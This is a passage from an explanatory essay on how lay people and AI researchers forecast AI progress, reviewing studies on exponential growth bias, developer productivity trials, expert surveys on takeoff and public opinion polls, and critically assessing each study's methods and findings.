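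More than half of the participants gave future dates for all four tasks that AI had already done. This is good evidence that they hadn't kept up with AI, but weak evidence that they had misjudged exponential growth. A poker program had beaten four professionals earlier that year, and someone who missed the news would give a late date however well they understood exponential growth. The cancer date is also doubtful, because the system Meikle describes, IBM's Watson, matched doctors' treatment choices in 99 per cent of cases, which isn't the same as identifying types of cancer. Meikle chose the tasks himself and accepts that people might have done better on others.

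At least one of the debatable tasks, programming, is now easier to judge. By late 2026, AI agents could finish programming jobs that take a skilled person about a week, so the median guess of 2030 for when AI would write programs comparable to people's was too late.

Meikle's second study suggests the opposite. He asked each of 388 people one of two questions that earlier researchers had put to AI experts. He predicted that lay people would give later dates than the experts had, but they gave the same dates or earlier ones.

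| Chance that it has happened | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that can do most jobs: lay people | 2021 | 2040 | 2055 |
| The same: experts | 2022 | 2045 | 2075 |
| A computer that passes an hour-long Turing test: lay people | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| The same: experts | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |

In the Turing test, a computer passes if a person who exchanges typed messages with it can't tell whether a human is replying. The "most jobs" question used Müller and Bostrom's definition, which is easier to meet than the definition of human-level AI given at the start. Meikle didn't have the experts' individual answers, so he couldn't test whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. The experts had also answered four to eight years earlier, and only 21 of them answered the Turing test question. Even so, a public that systematically expected too little from AI should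 not have expected more from it than the experts did.

In one study, the median participant expected a machine to organise a fundraiser in 2050. The median participant in the other gave a 50 per cent chance that a machine could do most human jobs by 2040, ten years earlier. Different people answered the two questions, and an expected year isn't quite the same as a 50 per cent chance, but the mismatch suggests that many people had no settled view of AI's future to base their answers on. A concrete task brings to mind everything a machine would have to get right, whereas "most human jobs" doesn't.

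Meikle also did not measure growth bias and expectations of AI in the same people. If the bias causes low expectations, those who did worst on the bank question should also give the latest dates for AI. He has shown that Americans misjudge compound interest and that they were behind on AI news in 2017, but without that comparison he has not shown that the first caused the second.

### Unwelcome conclusions

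Meikle's other three studies tested whether people believe less in progress when they dislike where it leads. In the fourth, he divided 802 people into two groups. One group chose how intelligent computers are compared with humans, from a million times less to a million times more, and how much more intelligent computers become each year, from 1 to 250 per cent. They were then shown what their two answers implied for 50 years later and rated their agreement from 1 to 7. For example, someone who thought humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers, and that computers improved by 50 per cent a year, would read that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. The other group answered the same questions about computers and chimpanzees.

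Average agreement was 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. Meikle concludes that people accept the premises but reject an unwelcome result. "Reject" is too strong, because 4 is the middle of the scale and both groups leaned slightly towards agreement. The gap is also small, at about 0.16 standard deviations (d = 0.16). A randomly chosen person from the chimpanzee group would agree more strongly than one from the human group about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

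Those averages include some people who were judging a computer that was still behind. If a participant put humans a million times ahead and chose growth of 25 per cent a year, humans would still be 14 times ahead after 50 years. Any growth rate of 50 per cent or more puts the computer ahead. Among the 318 people who chose such rates, agreement was 4.31 for humans and 4.89 for chimpanzees, a d of about 0.36. Meikle had predicted a larger difference in this group, which makes the result more convincing.

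People could have had good reasons for the difference, though. Humans are harder to surpass than chimpanzees, and that alone may make people doubt that computers will far surpass humans. The participants also chose their own starting points, so the two groups weren't necessarily judging equally extreme claims. And "600,000 times more intelligent" has no clear meaning, because intelligence has no agreed scale with a true zero. Meikle told participants that intelligence meant the ability to accomplish complex goals, but gave them no way to measure it. Someone who picked "1,000 times" because the survey required an answer could reasonably reject a conclusion calculated from it.

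The fifth study avoided these multiples. Its 639 participants read four predictions, including one that machines would be able to do most tasks that humans can do today by 2060. One group read only the prediction, another also read that this would free people to pursue their passions, and a third also read that it would create mass unemployment. Each participant wrote a paragraph about how they would feel if the prediction came true, then rated how strongly they agreed with it. Average agreement was 4.16 for the plain predictions, 4.15 for the pleasant ones and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones. The unpleasant ending lowered agreement by 0.39 standard deviations (d = 0.39) compared with the plain prediction, so a random person from the plain group would agree more strongly than one from the unpleasant group about 61 per cent of the time.

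Part of that drop may reflect sound logic. A prediction that machines will be able to do most tasks *and* cause mass unemployment can't be more likely than the prediction that they will be able to do most tasks. A participant who expected capable machines but trusted the economy to create new jobs should have agreed less, even without any wishful thinking. Pleasant endings also add a claim but didn't lower agreement, so logic alone can't explain the pattern. But participants may have found the pleasant endings more plausible than the unpleasant ones.

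The sixth study examined both biases together. Meikle told 909 people that by 2018 machines would either help with or replace people in 50,000 of America's 125 million jobs. The number would then rise each year by another 50,000, by 10 per cent or by 50 per cent. Participants wrote about the good or bad consequences, and rated a statement that machines would either help with essentially all jobs and bring prosperity, or replace people in essentially all jobs and bring poverty. The date in the statement was 4516 for the fixed increase, 2101 for 10 per cent growth and 2055 for 50 per cent growth.

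Agreement averaged 4.09 for the pleasant future and 3.48 for the unpleasant one (d = 0.34). It fell from 3.99 with the slowest growth to 3.63 with the fastest (d = 0.20). Meikle had also predicted that people would find fast growth especially hard to accept when it led to an unpleasant future, but the study detected no such effect with groups of about 150. He suggests that a larger sample might reveal one, but that possibility is no reason to believe the effect exists.

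The effect of growth rate has a simpler explanation than the bias. A statement about the year 4516 is easier to agree with than one about 2055 because it allows two and a half thousand years for something to happen. The 2055 date is also wrong, since 50,000 jobs growing at 50 per cent a year would become more than 125 million by 2038. The pleasant and unpleasant versions differ in more than their appeal, because it is easier for a machine to help with a job than to do it alone.

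In *Unaware and Unaccepting* (*Technology, Mind, and Behavior*, 2024), Meikle and Bonner report two experiments on these questions. According to the University of Kansas, they recruited several hundred Americans and again found that people resist unwelcome implications even when they have predicted the growth rate themselves. The dissertation's fourth study put participants in the same situation, so the same doubts about rational disagreement apply here.

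Another limitation is the dissertation's participants, who were Americans paid between 10 and 30 cents for each study. Between 59 and 65 per cent of them were women. Careless answers were also a problem, and Meikle mentions that participants in his online studies routinely fail questions that check their understanding. Because he assigned people to groups at random, carelessness probably made the differences between groups look smaller than they are. But the averages, such as the 2040 date for machines that can do most jobs, may not hold for Americans in general, and are even less likely to hold for ministers or company directors.

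Biases that have small effects in an experiment could have larger ones outside it. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by a former researcher on cognitive bias, argues that bias matters most when there is little direct evidence, and that it enters complex thinking at several stages. A person who dislikes a conclusion may read fewer articles in its favour, examine its arguments more harshly and forget them sooner. If each of five stages shifted the odds by 10 per cent in the same direction, the shifts would compound to 61 per cent. Arguing with someone who wants the opposite conclusion could undo much of that. Meikle's participants spent a few minutes on one survey, so his results don't show how large the effect becomes over years of reading and debate.

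### Fear and other motives

Motives can also raise expectations. A frightened person may dwell on dangerous machines until they seem close. An investor or a researcher whose career depends on rapid progress may want it to happen. Meikle suggests that the experts who predicted when a machine would pass the Turing test may have been too optimistic because many of them were working on the problem. Someone who resents AI companies may instead enjoy the thought that the technology will disappoint.

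The fifth study gives some evidence against the idea that fear raises expectations. Participants in the unpleasant group wrote about how they would feel if, for example, computers came to govern humans. If fear made such futures seem more likely, these participants should have agreed more than the other groups, but they agreed less. But writing one paragraph is very different from worrying about AI for years. Meikle also decided in advance which futures were unwelcome instead of asking each person, and some people would be glad to have a machine take over their job.

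In a larger set of experiments described by Neuroscience News, political scientists at the University of Zurich showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some read that AI was a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination. Researchers could use the same method to test whether fear inflates expectations if they also asked participants what AI would be able to do by a given year. Measuring worry alone would not be enough, because people can worry more about a danger without expecting it sooner.

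### How exponential AI progress is

Exponential growth bias lowers expectations of AI only if AI grows exponentially on the measure people have in mind. Meikle bases his argument on computing power, which he says has doubled about every two years. That is growth of 41 per cent a year, much less than the 100 per cent he compares it with elsewhere. Over 20 years, it multiplies computing power by about 1,000, while the higher rate would multiply it by about a million. Most of his participants still guessed too low at rates comparable to 41 per cent. When growth was 25 per cent, 79 per cent of them did so, and when it was 50 per cent, 98 per cent did.

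Ability need not grow as fast as computing power. Chess programs gained rating points at a nearly steady pace for six decades while computers became vastly more powerful, so a straight-line forecast of their ratings would have been nearly right. The same progress looks exponential if we measure it by the odds of winning.

METR's time horizons do grow exponentially, so they can be used to check how much the bias matters. Someone who started from the 50 minutes of March 2025 and added another 50 every seven months would have predicted a little over three hours for November 2026. Doubling every seven months instead gives six hours, still far short of the reported working week. Most of the error would therefore have come from assuming that the doubling time would stay the same, which teaching people about compound growth would not have corrected. Cotra's January 2026 forecast was too low for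 the same reason.

Assuming exponential growth can also lead people to expect too much. Meikle points out that a self-driving car 34 per cent as capable as a human driver is only one tripling away from matching one, and warns that people who expect linear progress would prepare too late. He asked the computer scientist Stuart Russell when such cars would drive 90 per cent of the miles in the United States. Russell, who called himself more pessimistic than most experts, said probably not until 2025 or 2030. The median answer from 100 people in one of Meikle's pilot studies was 2055, which he took as a sign that the public expects too little. But 2025 has passed, and people still drive most miles in the United States.

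Most exponential growth eventually runs into a limit. Schonger and Sele note that a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off, may describe the long run better. People who have seen many trends flatten may therefore have a sensible reason to guess low. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, nearly doubles in the first year and levels off at 100. After four years it is 14, close to the 16 that steady doubling would give. After ten years it is 91. Someone who added one each year would have guessed 11, and someone who kept doubling would have guessed 1,024.

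## Does using AI give people an accurate sense of it?

Meikle ran his first surveys in 2017, years before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, so his participants had little direct experience of the machines he asked about. People who now work with AI every day have far more experience, but in 2008 Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt that experience would be enough. He argued that every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human, so people evolved to predict minds by imagining themselves in the other's place. This works so well on humans that people don't notice how much it assumes. For example, an anthropologist who finds an unknown tribe doesn't report that its members eat, breathe and tell stories. People who use the same method on a machine fill the gaps in their knowledge with human traits, a habit called anthropomorphism.

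The argument leads to predictions about how people will judge AI. In humans, certain abilities usually go together. An adult who can't count the mugs in a picture probably can't do physics, and one who explains physics fluently can probably count. People who judge machines this way will think a machine is stupid when it fails at something easy, and capable when it talks well. They may also think it means well, because they usually take a patient and articulate helper to be kind. The encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes his further prediction that AI might seem to leap suddenly from the village idiot to Einstein, only because people imagine a huge distance between the two.

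*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's book website, also warns against the opposite mistake, which some people make when they picture AI as an ordinary machine that misunderstands its instructions, like a runaway lawnmower. They might not expect it to reach a goal by a route that nobody suggested.

### Guessing what else a model can do

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured what people conclude from a model's answers. Each participant read a question and estimated the chance that a language model would get it right. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these revisions across 79 kinds of task, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

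For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's minds. They later used BERT in place of the participants. It predicted that people would revise their estimate in 46 per cent of cases after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. For instance, people would probably expect less of a model on a hard chemistry question if it had failed an easy question about colours, but a right answer to the easy question probably wouldn't raise their expectations.

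This partly fits the prediction that people think a machine stupid when it fails at something easy. But they don't dismiss it completely, since more often than not they kept their estimate the same even after a wrong answer. Reacting more to wrong answers than to right ones could also be good reasoning, because someone who expects a model to get nine questions in ten right learns little from another right answer and a lot from a wrong one. The survey covered only language models, so it can't show whether people judge machines by the rules they use for humans.

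A generalisation about what an AI can do may look sensible and still be wrong, so a more capable model can leave its user with more wrong answers. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user soon learns to give the first model only arithmetic, and never gets a wrong answer. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects. If the three come up equally often, a third of the answers will be wrong.

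In one case from the study, Meta's Llama-2 correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy. This made people more confident that it could also say which of two acts was clearly wrong, stabbing someone or taking away a child's games as a punishment, but it answered that question incorrectly.

To compare eight models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched the answers:

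$$\ell = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the probability people gave that it would be right, and α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with an average score of 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, worst, with 0.466. When a wrong answer mattered 99 times as much, the order reversed, and GPT-4 came last, with 0.379 compared with Alpaca's 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high.

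The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The gap is only 0.013, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and human beliefs simulated by BERT. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers, and people gave both models' wrong answers a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right. The score also doesn't account for the number of wrong answers. GPT-4 gave fewer, so a user might encounter fewer errors with it even if they were slightly more overconfident about each one.

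These models date from 2023, and current ones rarely fail at simple arithmetic or obvious moral questions. But Kelly and colleagues' work on *Humanity's First Exam* showed that current models' strengths and weaknesses still differ from ours, so watching a model prove a theorem gives someone little reason to trust it to count mugs.

### Whether a clever machine seems kinder

People also infer a machine's motives from its ability. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine experiments on this with about 3,900 people in Britain. In one, 331 participants read either that AI would probably surpass the most intelligent humans or that it would never match them. Those who read the first prediction expected future AI to be more moral (3.20 against 2.57 on a scale from 1 to 7). They also trusted it more, but thought it more dangerous (5.08 against 4.05). Both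 groups expected it to be less moral than the average person.

Part of morality is a skill, so it is partly reasonable to infer morality from intelligence. A cleverer machine may well be better at predicting which acts people will condemn. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral understanding and about the motivation to be fair, help others and avoid harm. They told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those were. In one experiment, 362 people read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, whose intelligence rose from very low to superhuman after a scientific breakthrough. Ratings of moral understanding rose by about 2.4 points for both. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. Trust in OmegaAI rose by about two points, while trust in Tom barely changed.

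Participants responded as Yudkowsky's argument predicts, but possibly not for the reason he gave. If they were treating the machine as a person, they shouldn't have expected extra intelligence to improve OmegaAI's motives more than Tom's. Myers and Everett suggest that people think morality comes naturally to humans but that a machine would have to work it out. The AI's ratings may also have had more room to rise, because people trusted it less at the start. When participants in a later experiment were asked directly how much the breakthrough would change Tom and OmegaAI, they expected similar moral gains for both.

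People who infer good motives from intelligence may be roughly right about today's AI. More capable models tend to match human moral judgements better, but Myers and Everett attribute this to the work developers put into safety training. Many AI safety researchers hold that a machine of any intelligence could have almost any goal, an idea called the orthogonality thesis. If they are right, people who trust a model because it is clever will misplace their trust when they use a clever model whose developers skipped that training.

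Higher intelligence made AI seem more dangerous in four of the nine experiments, made it seem slightly less dangerous in two, and made no difference in the other three. This is weak support for the worry that admiration for AI makes people complacent. All nine relied on written descriptions, so they can't show how people react to a machine that talks well.

### A trial of felt speed

Speed should be easier to judge than motives because people can time it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR tested whether programmers could tell how much time AI saved them. They recruited 16 developers from large, well-known open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had spent five years on their project, which contained more than a million lines of code.

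Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of the time. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and paid them more for accurate answers.

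| | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken 48. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from 2 to 39 per cent, but even the low end is a slowdown, whereas the developers believed AI had made them faster. After months of use, they had lowered their estimate of the time AI saved only from 24 to 20 per cent.

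The developers judged time reasonably well in general. Their predictions of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real times, with or without AI. But they misjudged the difference that AI made, which they couldn't observe because nobody does the same task both with and without it. Some said that work with AI felt easier, which may also have misled them, because an easy hour can seem shorter than a hard one. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing instructions, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions.

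The trial's result may not apply to programmers in general, even in 2025, because these developers knew their projects unusually well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. Newcomers to a small project might have gained a lot. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers one complex task and found that AI cut their time by about 21 per cent, though with a wide margin of error. The trial also had only sixteen developers, a small group from which to draw conclusions about human judgement. But the experts, who knew the trial's design and had money at stake, made even less accurate estimates than the developers.

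### Newer tools, harder measurement

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. The uncertainty range for each figure included a slowdown of up to 9 per cent.

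The true time savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did said they had withheld some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Omissions like this can hide most of the benefit. A developer might have seven two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10 per cent, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI would cut the total from 34 hours to 14.6, a saving of 57 per cent, but if the developer leaves out the long task, the trial will measure a saving of only 10 per cent. But developers decided which tasks to leave out by guessing how much time AI would save, and the first trial had shown how poor such guesses can be. Conversations with participants convinced METR that AI was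 helping more than in early 2025, but METR considers the trial very weak evidence of how much.

Early in 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and company founders, how much they thought AI helped them. The median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were only between 1.4 and 2 times. Both kinds of estimate could be accurate. A researcher who uses AI to build a chart in one hour instead of six has worked six times as fast, but if the chart is worth only as much as half an hour of her normal work, she would have done better to skip it.

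Other answers suggest that respondents exaggerated. Seven of them put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of the seven, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Answers to two questions, one about time and one about value, should have matched but didn't. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking this is because they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for it. If so, reading one measurement taught them something that daily use hadn't. But they may also have corrected too much, or AI may help less with their work.

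METR (2026) also tried to measure the speedup from records instead of people's memories. It used transcripts of seven staff members' sessions with the programming agent Claude Code to estimate that the agent sped up the tasks they gave it by a factor of 1.5 to 13. It treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, partly because people choose tasks that suit the agent.

### More code than software

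Two studies from 2026 looked at what programmers produced instead of how fast they felt they were working. Output is easier to record than a feeling, but counting it can also mislead.

If a company tells its developers to use AI to double their pull requests (proposed code changes), a developer can split one large change into two small ones, so the number may double without any more work getting done. METR's first trial avoided this problem by deciding on the tasks before anyone knew whether AI would be allowed.

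One of the two studies followed the work through to the finished product. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang report that AI increased developers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent. The number of projects rose by 50 per cent and software releases by 30 per cent. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match. People have only so much time to try apps, however good they are, so this doesn't prove that the new apps were useless.

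Human work between writing code and releasing it seems to explain much of the shortfall. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million records of work at 718 companies that had adopted AI tools at different times. After companies adopted agents, their programmers wrote code more productively, but part of the time they saved became extra work for reviewers, who took longer, asked for revisions more often and left more comments.

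A programmer who says that AI has nearly tripled her output of code may be right, even if her company finds that it releases only 30 per cent more software. She sees her own drafts appear faster, but she doesn't see how much code is waiting for review.

### Self-reports and takeoff

People learn most from using AI when they get quick and complete feedback. A programmer finds out within minutes whether her code runs, and after a few dozen attempts she can learn which jobs in her own project an agent usually gets wrong. She learns much less about tasks unlike those she has tried, and almost nothing about how a month of her work would have gone without AI, which she would need to estimate to answer a survey about speed-ups.

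This matters for forecasts of takeoff because the easiest way to find out how much AI speeds up AI research is to ask the researchers, and their answers depend heavily on the wording. The medians in METR's survey ranged from a 1.4-fold gain to a threefold gain, although the same people were describing the same work. If the relationship behind Cotra's estimate (ten times the labour for twice the progress) also holds for smaller gains, a 1.4-fold gain in labour speeds up progress by 11 per cent, a twofold gain by 23 per cent and a threefold gain by 39 per cent. A forecaster who used the answer about speed instead of the lowest answer about value would therefore get more than three times the acceleration.

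Users' estimates can also be biased. The developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked at 0.84 times their speed without it. Anyone who put their answers into a model of takeoff would have entered a slowdown as a speedup. Subtracting the same error from every later survey would be a mistake, though, because the tools have improved and nobody has measured the current error.

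A trend in people's answers can be more reliable than any single answer, because a constant exaggeration cancels out. Respondents to METR's survey put the gain in the value of their work at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. But they gave all three numbers in one sitting, so the rise reflects what they remembered and expected in early 2026. METR hopes to ask the same people again, which would also show whether the 2027 forecast was accurate.

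Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring the models instead of asking their users. Lorica describes how METR's study of Anthropic examined employee surveys, but also the performance of released and unreleased models, staffing, and the computing power used for training. The finding that progress had doubled is based on the models' performance, mostly on tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier research.

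Surveys remain cheap, and they can be used in companies where nobody will run a trial. METR recommends asking managers about the value of their teams' work instead of asking individuals about their own speed. The median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. In a future survey, METR would like to give such answers real consequences by asking respondents what payment they would accept to lose AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them at random.

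## What do the public and AI researchers say they expect?

Unlike programmers who misjudge how much time AI saves them on work they have done, people who answer surveys about superintelligence have nothing to observe, so their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 123 participants said how soon machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one per cent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent chose "never", according to Müller and Bostrom, who obtained the unpublished results. In 2012 and 2013 they ran their own survey, which also asked how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level machines.

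### How soon superintelligence would follow

Müller and Bostrom told participants to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would one day exist, and asked how likely it was that far better machines would follow within two years and within thirty years.

AI Impacts has put similar questions to AI researchers since 2016. Its largest round is the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. All had published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals, and each saw only some of the questions.

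| Survey | Machines can already | Next step | Median chance within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | do most jobs as well as a typical human | greatly surpass every human in most professions | 10% | 75% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | do every task better and more cheaply than people | be vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | do every task better and more cheaply than people | make technology improve about ten times faster | 20% | 80% |

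Most researchers in both surveys therefore thought a takeoff within two years was unlikely but possible, and one within thirty years was more likely than not. Their answers varied widely. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the average probability given for a takeoff within thirty years was 62 per cent, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points.

AI Impacts also asked whether a version of Good's feedback loop argument was broadly correct. In this version, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. Just over half of those asked gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct.

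Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls the 2023 results full of contradictions and criticises answers including the 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years. That figure seems low, because machines at the starting point would already do AI research better and more cheaply than people, and AI Impacts counted a machine as "vastly better" even if it was only vastly cheaper. But progress could still be slow if r in the simple model of feedback is well below 1, so the answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The median doesn't show whether researchers had that in mind or simply thought that two years sounded short.

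AI Impacts ran another survey round in December 2024 and published the report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in 2026. The subtitle describes the researchers' views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the expected dates had moved earlier again.

### All tasks or all occupations

In 2023 AI Impacts asked some survey participants when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

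Participants may have answered the second question with laws, customers and trade unions in mind, although AI Impacts told them to consider only what was feasible. Question order may also have mattered, because the occupations group first gave dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon. Meikle's participants similarly gave a later date for one concrete task, organising a fundraiser, than for most human jobs.

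The answers also changed with the news, though less than with the wording. When AI Impacts asked the same questions in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the dates were 2060 and 2164. Fourteen months later they had moved forward by 13 and 48 years, which are large shifts but smaller than the 69-year gap between the two wordings. The later survey also asked about extinction in several ways. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, according to Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart.

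Analysts' choices also affect the headline date. Each participant gave only three year–probability pairs, such as a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2100. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst has to fit a curve to each participant's answers and then merge thousands of curves into one, and that both steps require judgement.

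Müller and Bostrom's results suggest how much such choices can matter. Their participants' median date for an even chance of human-level machines was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because a few people chose dates many centuries away. Neither figure includes anyone who answered "never". When asked for the date by which human-level machines would be 90 per cent likely, 28 of 170 people answered "never", and the median among the others was 2075. If "never" counted as the latest possible date, the median would be the date by which about 60 per cent of the others' answers fell, which must be 2075 or later.

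### What 25 researchers said in interviews

Interviews can show why people give such answers. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, researchers worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it.

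Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. So at least 11 people must have named automated research as a top risk while doubting that it would lead to explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limited computing power as a constraint. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and even people with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which.

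Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path from today's systems to automated research. Those at universities more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove, and were more sceptical of explosive growth. A researcher who had left one of the companies attributed the difference to first-hand experience, because people inside had watched one objection after another prove false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that a colleague who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

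Some interviewees pointed out that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies. Sceptics added that the companies have reason to exaggerate because they want to impress investors. Both groups therefore have motives that could bias their judgement, and where someone works doesn't settle whether they are right.

These 25 people are not typical AI researchers. Field and colleagues found some of them by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and others through recommendations from earlier interviewees. They invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk had probably thought about the subject more than most. Although 20 of the 25 were worried, we therefore can't conclude that 80 per cent of AI researchers are.

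### Whether the public expects too little

The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asks representative samples of American adults about future AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,099 people answered one round between May and July 2023. Some questions began "If you had to guess, how many years from now do you think that...?" The median answers were two years for artificial general intelligence and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

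The typical American expected superintelligence by 2028, while AI researchers asked a few months later gave only an even chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2047. Meikle also found that lay people's dates were no later than experts' in 2017. These results are evidence against the idea that lay people always expect too little from AI, because their dates should then have been later than the experts'.

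AIMS didn't define the three terms, so it is hard to judge whether those Americans expected too much. If "artificial general intelligence" meant AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a skilled person, the median of two years was too early. But participants expected it three years before human-level AI, so many of them may have meant something weaker. The medians for human-level AI and superintelligence were equal, perhaps because people expected an almost instant takeoff or because they didn't distinguish between the two.

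Swedes gave very different answers a year later. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take the survey reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, and 1,026 responded between June and October 2024. The survey first asked whether AI would ever lead to a given development, then asked only those who said yes when they expected it.

| Expected | AI does all types of jobs as well as humans | Superintelligent machines beyond human control |
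|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 13% | 10% |
| In 11 to 20 years | 10% | 14% |
| In more than 20 years | 5% | 11% |
| Never | 72% | 66% |

Part of the contrast with the American survey comes from how the researchers summarised the answers. The AIMS medians leave out everyone who answered "never". The typical Swedish answer was "never", but if those answers were left out too, the median for both developments would be between 11 and 15 years.

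The questions differed as well. The Swedish survey asked about "all types of jobs", and AI researchers gave much later dates when asked with that kind of wording. It also asked about a superintelligence beyond human control. Asking first whether something will ever happen also makes it easier to answer "no" than asking how many years it will take, which suggests that it will happen.

More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34 per cent) than AI that does all jobs as well as people (28 per cent). These answers can be consistent, because superintelligence concerns intellectual work, and someone can expect it while doubting that robots will ever do plumbing well. Among those who gave dates, people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly expected superintelligence slightly later than others. The correlation was only 0.14, so self-rated knowledge accounted for about 2 per cent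 of the variation.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a newer survey, found that 39 per cent of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 per cent of staff at the AI company Anthropic, which published the study. Even the public's figure is high by older standards. In a survey of 21 participants at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, the median date for a 50 per cent chance of AI doing Nobel-quality research was 2045.

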